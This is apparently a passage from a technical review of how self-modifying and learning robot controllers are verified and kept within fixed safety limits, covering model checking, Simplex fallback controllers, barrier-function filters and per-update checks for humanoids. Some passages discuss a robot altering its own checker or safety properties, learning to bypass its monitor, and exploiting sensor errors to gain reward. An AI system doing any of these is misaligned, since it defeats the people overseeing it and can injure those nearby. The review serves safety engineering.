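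| Change to a plan | Invariance property, shared plan | Response property, shared plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or an allowed action, or narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or stay in the current state | Preserved | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Move a condition to a new transition into a different state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
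| Add a transition or an allowed action, or widen a condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The changes that never need a check are also the least useful for learning, because they only remove options. A robot that has lost the use of a leg needs a gait it wasn't using before. Removing too many options can also leave a plan that permits no action sequences. Such a plan satisfies every property, since it has no sequence that could violate one, and Gordon notes that the learner must make sure it hasn't produced a useless plan. An empty plan would also be dangerous if the robot were lifting someone out of a bath.

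### Checking only what changed

For changes without a guarantee, Gordon designed faster checks that reuse the results of the previous check. If only one transition has changed, the search can start from the states that contain it and follow only the changed action at first. Everything the machines could do before reaching that transition is unchanged.

She also wrote two quicker tests for one type of change, widening a condition in a shared plan. The test for an invariance property checks only whether the newly allowed action is forbidden. The test for a response property rejects the new action if that action would be a trigger, or if the transition previously guaranteed the required response and the new action doesn't provide it.

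Gordon compared these methods with a full check on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. Each trial used three randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states, with 12 possible joint actions, built so that the property held at the start. The program then made one random change. She used five invariance and five response properties, with six trials of each, and gave the competing methods the same plans and the same change. These are the average times for the 45-state plans:

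| Change and property | Full check | Faster check |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to one of three separate plans, invariance | 0.40 s | Under 0.002 s |
| Any change to one of three separate plans, response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Widened condition in a shared plan, invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Widened condition in a shared plan, response, by restarting the search at the change | 2,871 s | 2,424 s |
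| Widened condition in a shared plan, response, by the quick test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The quick test for response properties was almost half a billion times as fast as the full check, but it does no search. In those trials, the full check found an average of about 12,500 errors per plan, and each error can set off another long search. When a change caused no errors, the full check for response properties took less than a second. The quick test also rejects many harmless changes. A third of its answers were false alarms for the 25-state plans, and half were for the 45-state plans. The method that restarted the search at the change raised no false alarms, but it cut the checking time by only about 16 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

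A false alarm is the safer mistake, because the robot only misses a change it could safely have made. Gordon points out that an agent could run the quick test on a long series of changes, until one passes, in far less time than fully checking one change would take.

Her results are for random plans, not robots. She also built the rover example and a board game in software and reports that the approach worked there. Her method can't handle properties with deadlines. It can show that the lander will eventually receive, but not that it will do so within ten seconds. This limit matters a good deal for physical machines, because a robot that is only guaranteed to brake eventually may brake too late. The method also can't handle plans that include probabilities, and it leaves open how an agent should repair a plan that fails.

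### Checking candidates before they fly

Gordon's agents modify a working plan step by step, but a damaged spacecraft may need an entirely new one. In *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies*, Greenwood and Song (2002) propose putting the model checker inside the evolutionary search. They argue that help from Earth would probably arrive too late, and that a spacecraft often can't evaluate a new control strategy without trying it, because it may be impossible to write a formula for how well the strategy should perform. The spacecraft therefore needs to know that a strategy is safe before trying it.

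In their procedure, an evolutionary algorithm generates candidate strategies as finite-state machines. A model checker examines each candidate and discards the unsafe ones. The spacecraft tries out the rest and scores their performance. It adopts the best one after a set number of generations, or sooner if it finds a suitable strategy.

The model checker in this scheme searches backwards. It begins with the states that violate the safety property, adds every state that can lead to one of them in a single step, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The strategy is safe if none of the collected states is a starting state. In the simplified rover example, the search would begin with rover I delivering and the lander transmitting. No other combination leads there, so the search would stop at once and the plans would pass. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the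 machine and the length of the property. Greenwood and Song expect it to be short, because model checkers have handled hundreds of thousands of states and control strategies usually have far fewer.

The paper is a two-page proposal without an experiment, so it doesn't show how many candidates would survive the check or whether the survivors would work well. If nearly all candidates failed, the search would have little to select from. The checker also only passes or fails each candidate, which gives the search no way to distinguish a strategy with one small fault from a hopeless one.

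A similar combination has also worked on ordinary software. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, combined model checking and testing with genetic programming, a type of evolutionary algorithm that evolves whole programs or formulas. They report solving some hard programming problems and correcting faulty code. But a person had to set up and tune the search, and it didn't always find a program with all the required properties.

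### Evolving a controller together with its proof

A list of states suits a plan such as "collect, then deliver", but it suits a swinging pendulum less well, because the angle and speed can take infinitely many values. For such systems, *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2020) evolves two formulas at once, the controller and a function V that serves as the evidence that the controller is safe.

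V assigns a number to every state of the system. In the simplest case, where the system moves smoothly and never jumps from one state to another, it has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero or less in every state where the system may start;
- V is above zero everywhere on the boundary of the safe region;
- wherever V is zero or less and the system hasn't yet reached its goal, V falls at no less than some fixed rate.

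Together these conditions keep the system inside the safe region on its way to the goal. V starts at or below zero and can only fall, but it would have to rise above zero for the system to reach the boundary. The system must eventually reach the goal because V can't keep falling without limit inside a bounded region.

For example, suppose a cart on a straight track starts within 0.5 metres of the middle, must stay within 1 metre of it, and should get to within 0.1 metres. Its position x is measured in metres from the middle, negative on the left and positive on the right. The controller sets the cart's velocity to −x, so it always drives towards the middle. The function V = x² − 0.5 can be used to check that this is safe. At the start, V is at most −0.25, and at the ends of the safe stretch it is 0.5. V changes at a rate of −2x² per second, so it falls by at least 0.02 per second until the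 cart is within 0.1 metres of the middle. All three conditions hold, so the cart is safe from every permitted starting point. If a mutation changed the velocity to +x, V would rise instead, and any starting point outside the goal would be a counterexample.

Verdier and Mazo use the evolutionary algorithm to find both formulas. It first scores each pair on a limited number of sample states. When a pair satisfies the conditions at every sample, a program called dReal tries to prove that they hold at all states. If dReal can't, it returns a region in which a condition fails or nearly fails. The algorithm adds states from that region to its samples and scores later candidates on them too. A pair gets the full score of 1 only once dReal has proved every condition.

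A controller evolved against a test may work only on the sampled states. Such a controller would fail the final check, which covers every state in the model. The results are also compact formulas that an engineer can read.

Verdier and Mazo demonstrated the method on several systems, including a pendulum, a pendulum on a cart, and versions in which the controller reads its sensors only at intervals. Their five basic test systems have only two or three variables each. The method may also fail to find a suitable controller even if one exists. Verdier and Mazo ran it on 14 processor cores before any controller went into use, so it is closer to a design tool than to something a robot could run during a fall.

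### When the model is wrong

Greenwood and Song say their safety check is guaranteed to be correct because the finite-state machine describes every aspect of the control strategy, but it does not fully describe the spacecraft. Whether it is safe to fire a thruster for ten seconds depends on the fuel lines and on which way the craft is pointing. Damage, one of the main reasons for evolving a new strategy, may also make the engineers' description of the craft wrong.

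The proof for Gordon's rovers also assumes that they act in step and that each one correctly detects, or is told, what the others have just done. If dust blocks the radio link, the lander may not receive the message that rover I is delivering, and may transmit at the same time. The real machines would then violate the property, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

A verifier's model can also contain the errors that an evolutionary search exploits. A verifier using Godzik and colleagues' model, which left out inertia, would have certified that their robot, shuttling back and forth on the spot, never hit anything.

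A robot's body can also change while its controller stays the same. A proof that the delivery robot always stops before it reaches a person would need to assume a deceleration of at least 1.67 metres per second squared. The robot's brakes achieved that when new but not when worn, so the proof would no longer apply. Makers of robots with fixed controllers therefore also have reason to repeat the verification when the body changes.

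Still, a proof of this kind is useful because it shows exactly what the robot's safety depends on. Unlike a record of safe running hours, it gives a threshold, so the robot can measure its deceleration every morning and stay parked if the figure is below 1.67.

### Large neural networks

Most current humanoids use neural networks, which take continuous inputs, so a verifier can't check every case individually. One common approach is to calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. If those limits are too loose to show whether the controller is safe, the verifier splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

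Suppose a small network sets a robot's speed to max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where the input x lies between −1 and 1. The speed can never exceed 1. But a verifier that bounds each term separately gets a maximum of 1 for each, so it can prove only that the speed is at most 2. If the safety limit is 1.5, this bound doesn't show whether the speed stays within it. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. Only max(0, −x) contributes below zero and only max(0, x) contributes above it, so the speed is at most 1 in both halves, which is within the limit.

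The number of parts can grow very fast as inputs are added. Splitting each input's range in half gives 8 parts for three inputs and more than a billion for 30. Good verifiers choose their splits carefully and calculate tighter limits, but hard cases can still take too long.

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools took part in the final evaluation on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers allowed up to six hours for each set, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines calculated limits with splitting, came first. Kaulen and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as "an open problem".

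Many of the properties that such tools can prove are also narrower than the ones a robot's owner cares about. In one example from the competition rules, the tool has to prove that a network for recognising handwritten digits gives the same answer for one image if the image changes by no more than a set amount. A similar proof for a household robot might show that it recognises a hand in a particular photograph even with slight noise. The proof would not cover other hands, and nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain one.

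A proof about a network alone is also not enough to show that a robot is safe, because each action changes what the robot senses next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, distinguishes tools that check only the network from tools that check the network together with the system it controls. Tools of the second kind calculate which states the system could be in after each step. Their approximation errors add up, so their guarantees cover only a limited period. A proof based on a function such as V has no such time limit, because V's conditions apply at every step.

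Researchers can now produce proofs of that kind for small neural controllers. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural network that uses magnetism to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The system has three variables, and dReal confirmed the conditions across the whole region the researchers specified. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reduces the work by giving the network for V a structure that automatically satisfies some of the conditions, so the verifier only has to prove that V falls. It still describes producing a neural controller and its proof together as challenging.

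Larger systems are much harder to verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports a verifier, tested on six simulated systems, that runs on graphics processors and is much faster than earlier ones. The computation it needs still grows rapidly with the number of variables, and the paper calls very large systems "a fundamental challenge". Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, report the same difficulty when exact methods are applied to large systems or to networks with many layers. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting camera images.

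Learning makes a neural network harder to verify again. When one of Gordon's agents changes a single transition, the verifier can focus on that transition. A training step in a neural network usually changes a large share of the weights slightly, so even a small update can affect the output for almost any input. A maker could instead verify a small, fixed component that overrides dangerous actions and leave the network itself unproved.

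### Why some kinds of change have to be ruled out

Faster computers will make it possible to prove larger controllers safe, but they won't produce a checker that works for every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

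No checker can decide, for every possible controller, whether it will ever swing a robot's arm. For any program Q, someone could write a controller that keeps the arm still while it runs Q, then swings the arm if Q finishes. A checker that could tell whether this controller ever swings the arm could also tell whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

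The theorem still allows proofs that particular controllers are safe, and checkers for restricted classes of controllers. It also doesn't strictly apply to a real robot's computer, which has limited memory and so a finite number of states. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far more than any search could visit one by one.

The same difficulty arises with formulas. Verdier and Mazo point out that no procedure can decide all the inequalities their conditions may involve, so they use dReal, which allows a small margin of error in one direction. If dReal reports that no state violates a condition, the condition is proved, but a reported possible violation may mean either that the condition is false or that it is true by too small a margin for dReal to verify.

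A robot that checks its own changes therefore needs limits on what it may change. Gordon restricts her agents to finite plans and a short list of mutations. Verdier and Mazo use a grammar that specifies which formulas the search may build. The maker of a household robot might similarly let the robot rearrange the branches of a small behaviour tree but not rewrite the code that moves its arm. The maker would also have to prevent the robot from altering the checker or the list of safety properties, since otherwise the robot could make a dangerous change pass.

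Within those limits, the robot can reject any change that has not been proved safe. It will then reject some harmless changes, as Gordon's quick test did. This may only slow a household robot's learning, but a robot that has to recover from damage within seconds may not find a change that passes in time.

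## Can learning be confined within fixed safety limits?

A robot may learn faster than anyone can re-verify its controller, but it can still be safe if the part that learns doesn't have final control of the motors. Bounded learning therefore divides the controller into a part that can change and a fixed part that can override the changing part's commands. Engineers check the fixed part before release. Their proofs need to cover only that part, which can be far smaller than the neural network it supervises.

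*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that participants in discussions at Shonan identified this kind of enforcement during operation as a practical complement to testing and proof, particularly while nobody can fully verify realistic learning systems. The fixed part should step in at thresholds supplied by tests and enforce properties supplied by verification.

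### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture began as a way to change a machine's software while the machine was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that had found a way to raise a factory's yield and quality. The line manager did not want to use it, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

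Critical systems at the time often ran the same program on several computers and acted on the majority result. This protects against broken hardware, but Sha and colleagues point out that it also obstructs improvement. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new program makes the whole system fail.

Simplex uses different controllers instead of identical copies. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

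In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but can't prove that the fast one is. They can still use the fast one, because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. If the fast program finishes on time with a properly sorted list, the system uses that list. Otherwise the slow program does the sorting.

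A robot's monitor rejects a command if the simple controller could no longer bring the robot to safety afterward. The monitor doesn't have to check whether the command is correct, which it often can't do.

The monitor therefore has to switch early enough for the simple controller to stop the robot before it reaches a person. The delivery robot's new brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, so if its simple controller only brakes, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. Sha and colleagues prove that, in a version of Simplex with three computers, the other two replace a faulty leader within two sampling periods of the fault becoming detectable. If a period lasts 0.05 seconds, the robot travels up to another 0.1 metres before the switch, so the fault must be detectable at least 0.35 metres from a person. At 2 metres per second, the distance is 1.2 metres.

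*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls designing this switching rule the key challenge in Simplex. The paper's rule for self-driving cars calculates the region the car could reach within a short time, and switches to the safety controller if that region touches an obstacle or the region another car could reach.

Sha and colleagues also use the architecture to install new software in stages. The new program first receives live data and calculates commands, which the system monitors but doesn't carry out. Once the new program's output has settled, the system turns the old program off and the new one on. If a switch involving several programs fails, the system can return to the old versions. In a demonstration with a pendulum balanced upright, members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues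 report that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it.

These results depend on separating the unproved program from the trusted one. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time and works correctly despite those faults. In the 1995 design, the safety controller can have priority over other programs for processor time and handles their communication with the rest of the system. A robot that rewrites its own software needs the same separation, because otherwise it could learn to bypass the monitor.

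### Finding a safe fallback

A fighter jet's fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground through a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The Boeing 777's fallback is more elaborate. According to Sha, it is a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

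A humanoid is a harder case because it falls over, possibly onto someone, if it cuts power to its motors in mid-stride. Its simple controller must at least keep it balanced, and proving that a balancing controller works on every floor is difficult.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) acknowledges that a provably safe fallback can be difficult to create, and instead checks the fallback's actions while the robot runs. The fallback controller proposes a short sequence of actions to follow the learner's next command, and the monitor checks that sequence. If it passes, the robot carries out the learner's command and keeps the sequence in reserve. If it fails, the robot follows the last sequence that passed. The fallback controller can therefore contain errors without making the robot unsafe, because the safety proof depends on the monitor and its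 model of the robot. A poor fallback controller will still interrupt the learner more often.

### Learning from the fallback controller

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge once it has taken over. That would end a robot's learning at its first serious mistake. Phan and colleagues let the monitor return control to the neural network when it is safe, and they retrain the network while the system is running. Their test cases included an artificial pancreas and a ground rover that had to reach a target among obstacles.

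*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the simple controller as a teacher. The paper defines a safe region with a formula that turns the robot's state into a single number, from 0 at the centre of the region to 1 at its edge. The learner, already trained in simulation, practises on the physical robot while this number is low. When the number reaches a threshold below 1, the simple controller takes over for a set number of control steps and moves the robot back towards the centre.

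During those steps, the system also replaces the learner's commands in its training data with the simple controller's. The learner therefore trains on a safe response to the situation it had mishandled. Both controllers run continuously, so a safe command is ready when the system switches. Cao and colleagues tested the system on a pole balanced on a cart and on a physical four-legged robot. They say its safety doesn't depend on whether the learner ever succeeds.

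That guarantee depends on how well the teacher's model describes the machine. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* that a fixed fallback controller becomes unreliable if the ground differs greatly from its model, for instance after freezing rain. Their teacher recalculates its model and its commands from current sensor readings each time it takes over. They tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

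Their change makes the fallback more useful outdoors, but the trusted part now changes too. It is an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself by a fixed rule, and its proof assumes that the remaining error in the model stays within a stated bound. If a patch of ice breaks this assumption, the learner and its teacher could both be wrong at the same time.

### A filter on every command

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A safety filter lets the learner keep control and changes each command only as much as safety requires. One common way to build such a filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition that the filter enforces:

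rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The number α sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. When the robot is far from danger, h is large and may fall fast. As h approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all.

For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, the distance falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes:

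v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres. If the learner outputs 0.1 metres per second at 0.7 metres, the filter does not change the command. If it outputs 2 or even 20 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2.

Even if the learner always proposes the highest speed it can, the gap between the robot and the 0.5-metre limit shrinks by about 63 per cent each second. Starting from 2 metres, the robot is at 1.05 metres after one second and 0.57 after three, and it never reaches 0.5. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it holds for a neural network, an evolved controller or a program that rewrites itself.

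The filter also leaves harmless movement unchanged. Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from the person and the learner commands a speed of 0.6 metres per second towards them and 0.8 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.2 and keeps the sideways speed at 0.8, so the robot can still go round them.

A computer applies the filter in steps, which must be short. If the robot held a speed of 1.5 metres per second for two seconds before the next check, it would travel 3 metres and hit the person on the way. Yang and colleagues prove that the method carries over to discrete steps with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less typical in simulation.

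### When the sensor or the model is wrong

The filter calculates its speed limit from the distance the sensor reports. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far. At a true distance of 0.7 metres it reports 1 metre, so the filter allows 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps proposing 2 metres per second.

| True distance to the person | Speed with an accurate sensor | Speed with a sensor that reads 0.3 m too far |
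|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | The robot doesn't get this close | 0 |

The robot with the faulty sensor crosses the 0.5-metre limit at 0.3 metres per second and keeps approaching until it is almost 0.2 metres away. The filter's program and proof are both correct, and its log would record no violation.

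If the maker knows that the sensor's error is never more than 0.3 metres, the maker can raise the limit in the formula to 0.8 metres. The robot then always stays at least 0.5 metres away. But when the reading is accurate, the robot stops 0.8 metres away, which may be too far to hand someone a cup.

Learning can make a sensor fault worse. Suppose the sensor overestimates distance only beside dark curtains, and the robot earns a higher score for faster deliveries. The filter lets the robot move faster past the curtains, so a robot that learns by trying different routes will tend to choose the one beside them, much as an evolutionary search finds the errors in a simulator. If the robot is also allowed to retrain the software that estimates distance, the filter's input can drift, which changes the filter's effect even if the filter itself stays the same.

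The rule also assumes that the robot reaches the permitted speed at once. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the person, moving towards them at 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by only 0.5 metres per second squared. The filter lowers the permitted speed correctly, but the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it hits the person at 0.5 metres per second.

The robot may also have to respond to people moving. If someone 0.7 metres away walks towards it at 1 metre per second, it would have to back away at 0.8 metres per second to satisfy the condition, but there may be a wall or another person behind it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method for humanoids working in tight spaces, such as the inside of a cabinet, where many limits apply and can conflict. The method relaxes the limits while keeping the violations as small as possible. That is probably the best a trapped robot can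 do, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

A filter uses computing power at every step, and on a humanoid it must rely on noisy estimates of the robot's position. Yang and colleagues therefore use the filter only while the robot trains in simulation. They also penalize the learner whenever it proposes a command that the filter has to correct, and they expect the finished policy to avoid such commands without the filter.

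They compared several versions of this training in a simple simulation where an agent had to cross a room to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows the share of 1,000 random rooms in which the agent succeeded.

| Safety measures in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
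| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than an agent with no safety training. During training, the filter had corrected the agent's bad commands before they could cause a collision, so training did little to stop the agent from proposing them. Makers should therefore expect robots that learn with a filter to keep needing it, and should design them to stop if it fails.

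In tests without the filter, training with both measures beat training with the penalty alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's movements in training, with scores of 91.7 per cent for both measures and 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone.

They also trained policies for a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. One barrier function measured the gap between the robot and an obstacle, treating both as cylinders. Another measured the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next stair. Without a filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to move straight towards them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, whereas a robot using a policy trained without the barrier functions caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations, without success rates.

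The G1's caution is part of its learned policy, and no separate filter checks the policy's commands before they reach the motors. That may be acceptable if the maker freezes the policy and tests it. If the robot kept learning after release, the new training could weaken its caution along with anything else it had learned. The simulated agents that combined both measures also failed about 7 times in 100 without the filter and once in 100 with it, which is a good reason to keep the filter wherever the robot's computer and sensors can support it.

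### Exploring only where a model is confident

The filter needs a formula for danger, but engineers can't always write one in advance. For example, a care robot may have to learn how fast it can safely wipe a patient's arm with a sponge when nobody knows exactly how the force on the skin depends on the speed. It can explore cautiously with a statistical model that predicts the force at each speed and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Gaussian processes are a common choice. The uncertainty of their predictions is small near speeds the robot has tried and grows further away.

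The robot tries a speed s only if even a pessimistic prediction is safe:

μ(s) + 2σ(s) ≤ 15 newtons

Here μ is the predicted force, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and 15 newtons is the limit. Suppose the robot has tried only 0.10 metres per second. For 0.15, it predicts 7 newtons with a standard deviation of 2, so the pessimistic figure is 11 and it may try that speed. For 0.25, it predicts 9 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives 17, so it may not. It tries 0.15 and measures 7 newtons. The new measurement reduces the standard deviation at 0.25 to 2.5. The pessimistic figure there is now 14, and the robot may go on to that speed. (The figures are made up.)

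Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used a method of this type, called SafeOpt, to tune the controller of a small quadrotor in flight. Such methods must start from settings already known to be safe and expand the safe range outwards, so they may never find a good setting on the far side of a dangerous one. For example, if a robot's arm shakes violently at medium speeds but not at high ones, the robot will stay with low speeds.

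The confidence is also only as reliable as the model's assumptions. A Gaussian process usually assumes that the force changes smoothly with speed. If the sponge catches on a plaster at 0.2 metres per second, measurements at lower speeds would not predict the sudden jump in force.

Even a perfectly calibrated model leaves some risk. A trial whose predicted result is two standard deviations inside the safety limit has about a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding it. Over 100 such independent trials, the chance of at least one violation is about 90 per cent. Methods meant to guarantee safety over a whole series of trials therefore use wider margins, which slow learning.

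Nguyen and colleagues describe ways to combine this approach with barrier functions. One system predicts where a person's hand will move and keeps the robot further away when the prediction is uncertain. Another learns the barrier function from data gathered in use, so the safe region can change as the robot's body and surroundings change. However, the robot is then no longer using the limit that engineers checked before release.

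They also suggest using uncertainty to decide how large an update a robot may make. For example, after a technician replaces a humanoid's gripper, the robot's predictions about grasping are unreliable, so it should make only a small correction and check it again after a few attempts. It may make larger changes as its predictions improve. This approach is dangerous when the model is confident but wrong, because the robot would then make large changes when it should be making small ones.

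### What adaptive flight control took for granted

Aircraft designers faced these problems decades before anyone built a humanoid robot that learns. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) traces adaptive control to the 1950s, when aircraft were one of its early uses. A tail surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so a response that is right at high altitude can be far too strong lower down.

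NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes to the edge of space, and one had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The controller raised its gain, or how strongly it responded to an error, until the control system just began to oscillate. It was supposed to lower the gain if the oscillation grew.

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 81 kilometres. An electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft then pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke apart, killing him.

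The accident board attributed the loss of control to the electrical disturbance, distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. It found that the adaptive controller then caused the break-up. The controller's gain should have dropped as the aircraft fell into thicker air, but the tail surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, the gain stayed high, and the oscillation continued.

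In 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the accident. The MH-96 adjusted its gain by a rule that had no proof of stability. In the researchers' simulations, a later type of adaptive controller, whose rule was derived from such a proof, kept the aircraft stable in conditions where a model of the MH-96 did not.

Proofs of that kind also have limits, as Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in the early 1980s when they examined adaptive controllers with published stability proofs. The proofs assumed that the machine under control had a particular form. In Rohrs's best-known example, this was a very simple machine whose output moved smoothly to its new level over a few seconds after a change in the command. Feedback can't make such a machine unstable, however high the gain.

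Rohrs and colleagues then added a small, fast effect of the sort that a motor or sensor might contribute. It died away within about a third of a second, so an engineer could easily have left it out of the model. With this effect included, the behaviour of the machine under a constant feedback gain k depends on the solutions of:

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

Disturbances fade only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so the gain k must stay below about 17. The adaptive rule placed no such limit on k. The proofs were correct, but only for a slightly different machine. On this one, a steady disturbance, or a command that oscillated at certain frequencies, left a small error that no gain could remove. The rule kept adjusting the gain until the machine became unstable.

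Engineers responded by putting fixed limits on the adaptation. They stopped it when the error was small enough to be noise, and they capped the gain. A cap of 10 would keep the gain in this example well below 17, but to choose the cap, someone has to know roughly how large the missing effect could be.

Modern learning robots usually change much more than a gain. Leite and colleagues note that classical adaptive control adjusts numbers inside a fixed structure, while the controllers they study also add and remove their own rules. They consider it risky to let such a controller develop from nothing while it is running an unstable machine. They suggest precautions including a conservative fallback controller, limits on motor commands, and a trial period in which new rules run without controlling anything, much as in Simplex. Feng and colleagues, writing about robots that redesign their own models,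 say there are still too few theoretical guarantees that such changes will be stable or safe.

### Checks on each update to a humanoid

Filters and fallback controllers deal with single commands. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a humanoid also check every update to itself before using it. They put the quickest check first, so that the robot can reject an excessive change without running a simulation.

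| Check | What it requires | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | One update may change the robot only a little, so that people can notice and undo a bad one | Many small steps can add up to a large one |
| Simulated trial | The new version must first work in a simulator or a learned model of the world | The simulation may not match the robot |
| No loss of safety-critical skills | Scores on a protected list of skills must not fall | Rare skills need many tests |
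| Agreement with the operator's intent | The robot's goals must still match what people want from it | The robot may have written some of its goals itself |
| Human control | People can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock some components | Restoring a version doesn't undo an injury |

Developers already use some of these ideas. Nguyen and colleagues count CBF-RL as an example of limiting the size of a change, because its filter keeps the trained policy's commands close to safe ones. They also describe a G1 whose learned walking policy works with a separate foothold planner that people can understand. The robot crossed a beam 0.2 metres wide twenty times without failing. Twenty successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

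Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the third check. The check matters because an update can raise a robot's overall score while removing a skill it rarely uses. Suppose a humanoid learns to carry laundry faster, and its success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent. In the same update, its chance of stopping in time when a child runs in front of it drops from 99 to 80 per cent. If a child does this once in a thousand trips, the loss lowers the overall success rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a check on the average would pass the update.

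To catch the loss, the maker has to test that skill separately and often. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that the robot still stops at least 99 times in 100. The maker would have to run most of these tests in simulation. ROBO-COP checks each update for lost skills, but only those that complete tasks.

The protected list also can't preserve everything, because some knowledge becomes outdated. For example, a humanoid with a new hand should forget how hard the old one gripped. Nguyen and colleagues say robots need to lose outdated knowledge while keeping what matters for safety, and they treat this as an open problem.

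The fourth check is difficult to automate. Nguyen and colleagues point to ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into rules and checks another software agent's actions against them. Its recall was 90.1 per cent, so it missed about one in ten of the cases it should have caught. They suggest that a version for humanoids could check proposed updates as well as actions.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that an outdated model of the robot's own body can undermine every other safety mechanism. If the simulator still models the brakes as new when they have worn to half their strength, it will show the robot stopping in 0.25 metres when it needs 0.5. An update that makes the robot brake later may then pass its simulated trial. The 300 simulated tests with a running child would pass too, because they use the same wrong figure. The same error can affect a safety filter or fallback controller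 that relies on the body model, so later layers of protection may fail in the same situation as the earlier ones.

A braking test every morning would catch the error if the robot refused all updates whenever the result didn't match the simulator. Restoring an earlier version of the controller wouldn't help, because the brakes would still be worn.

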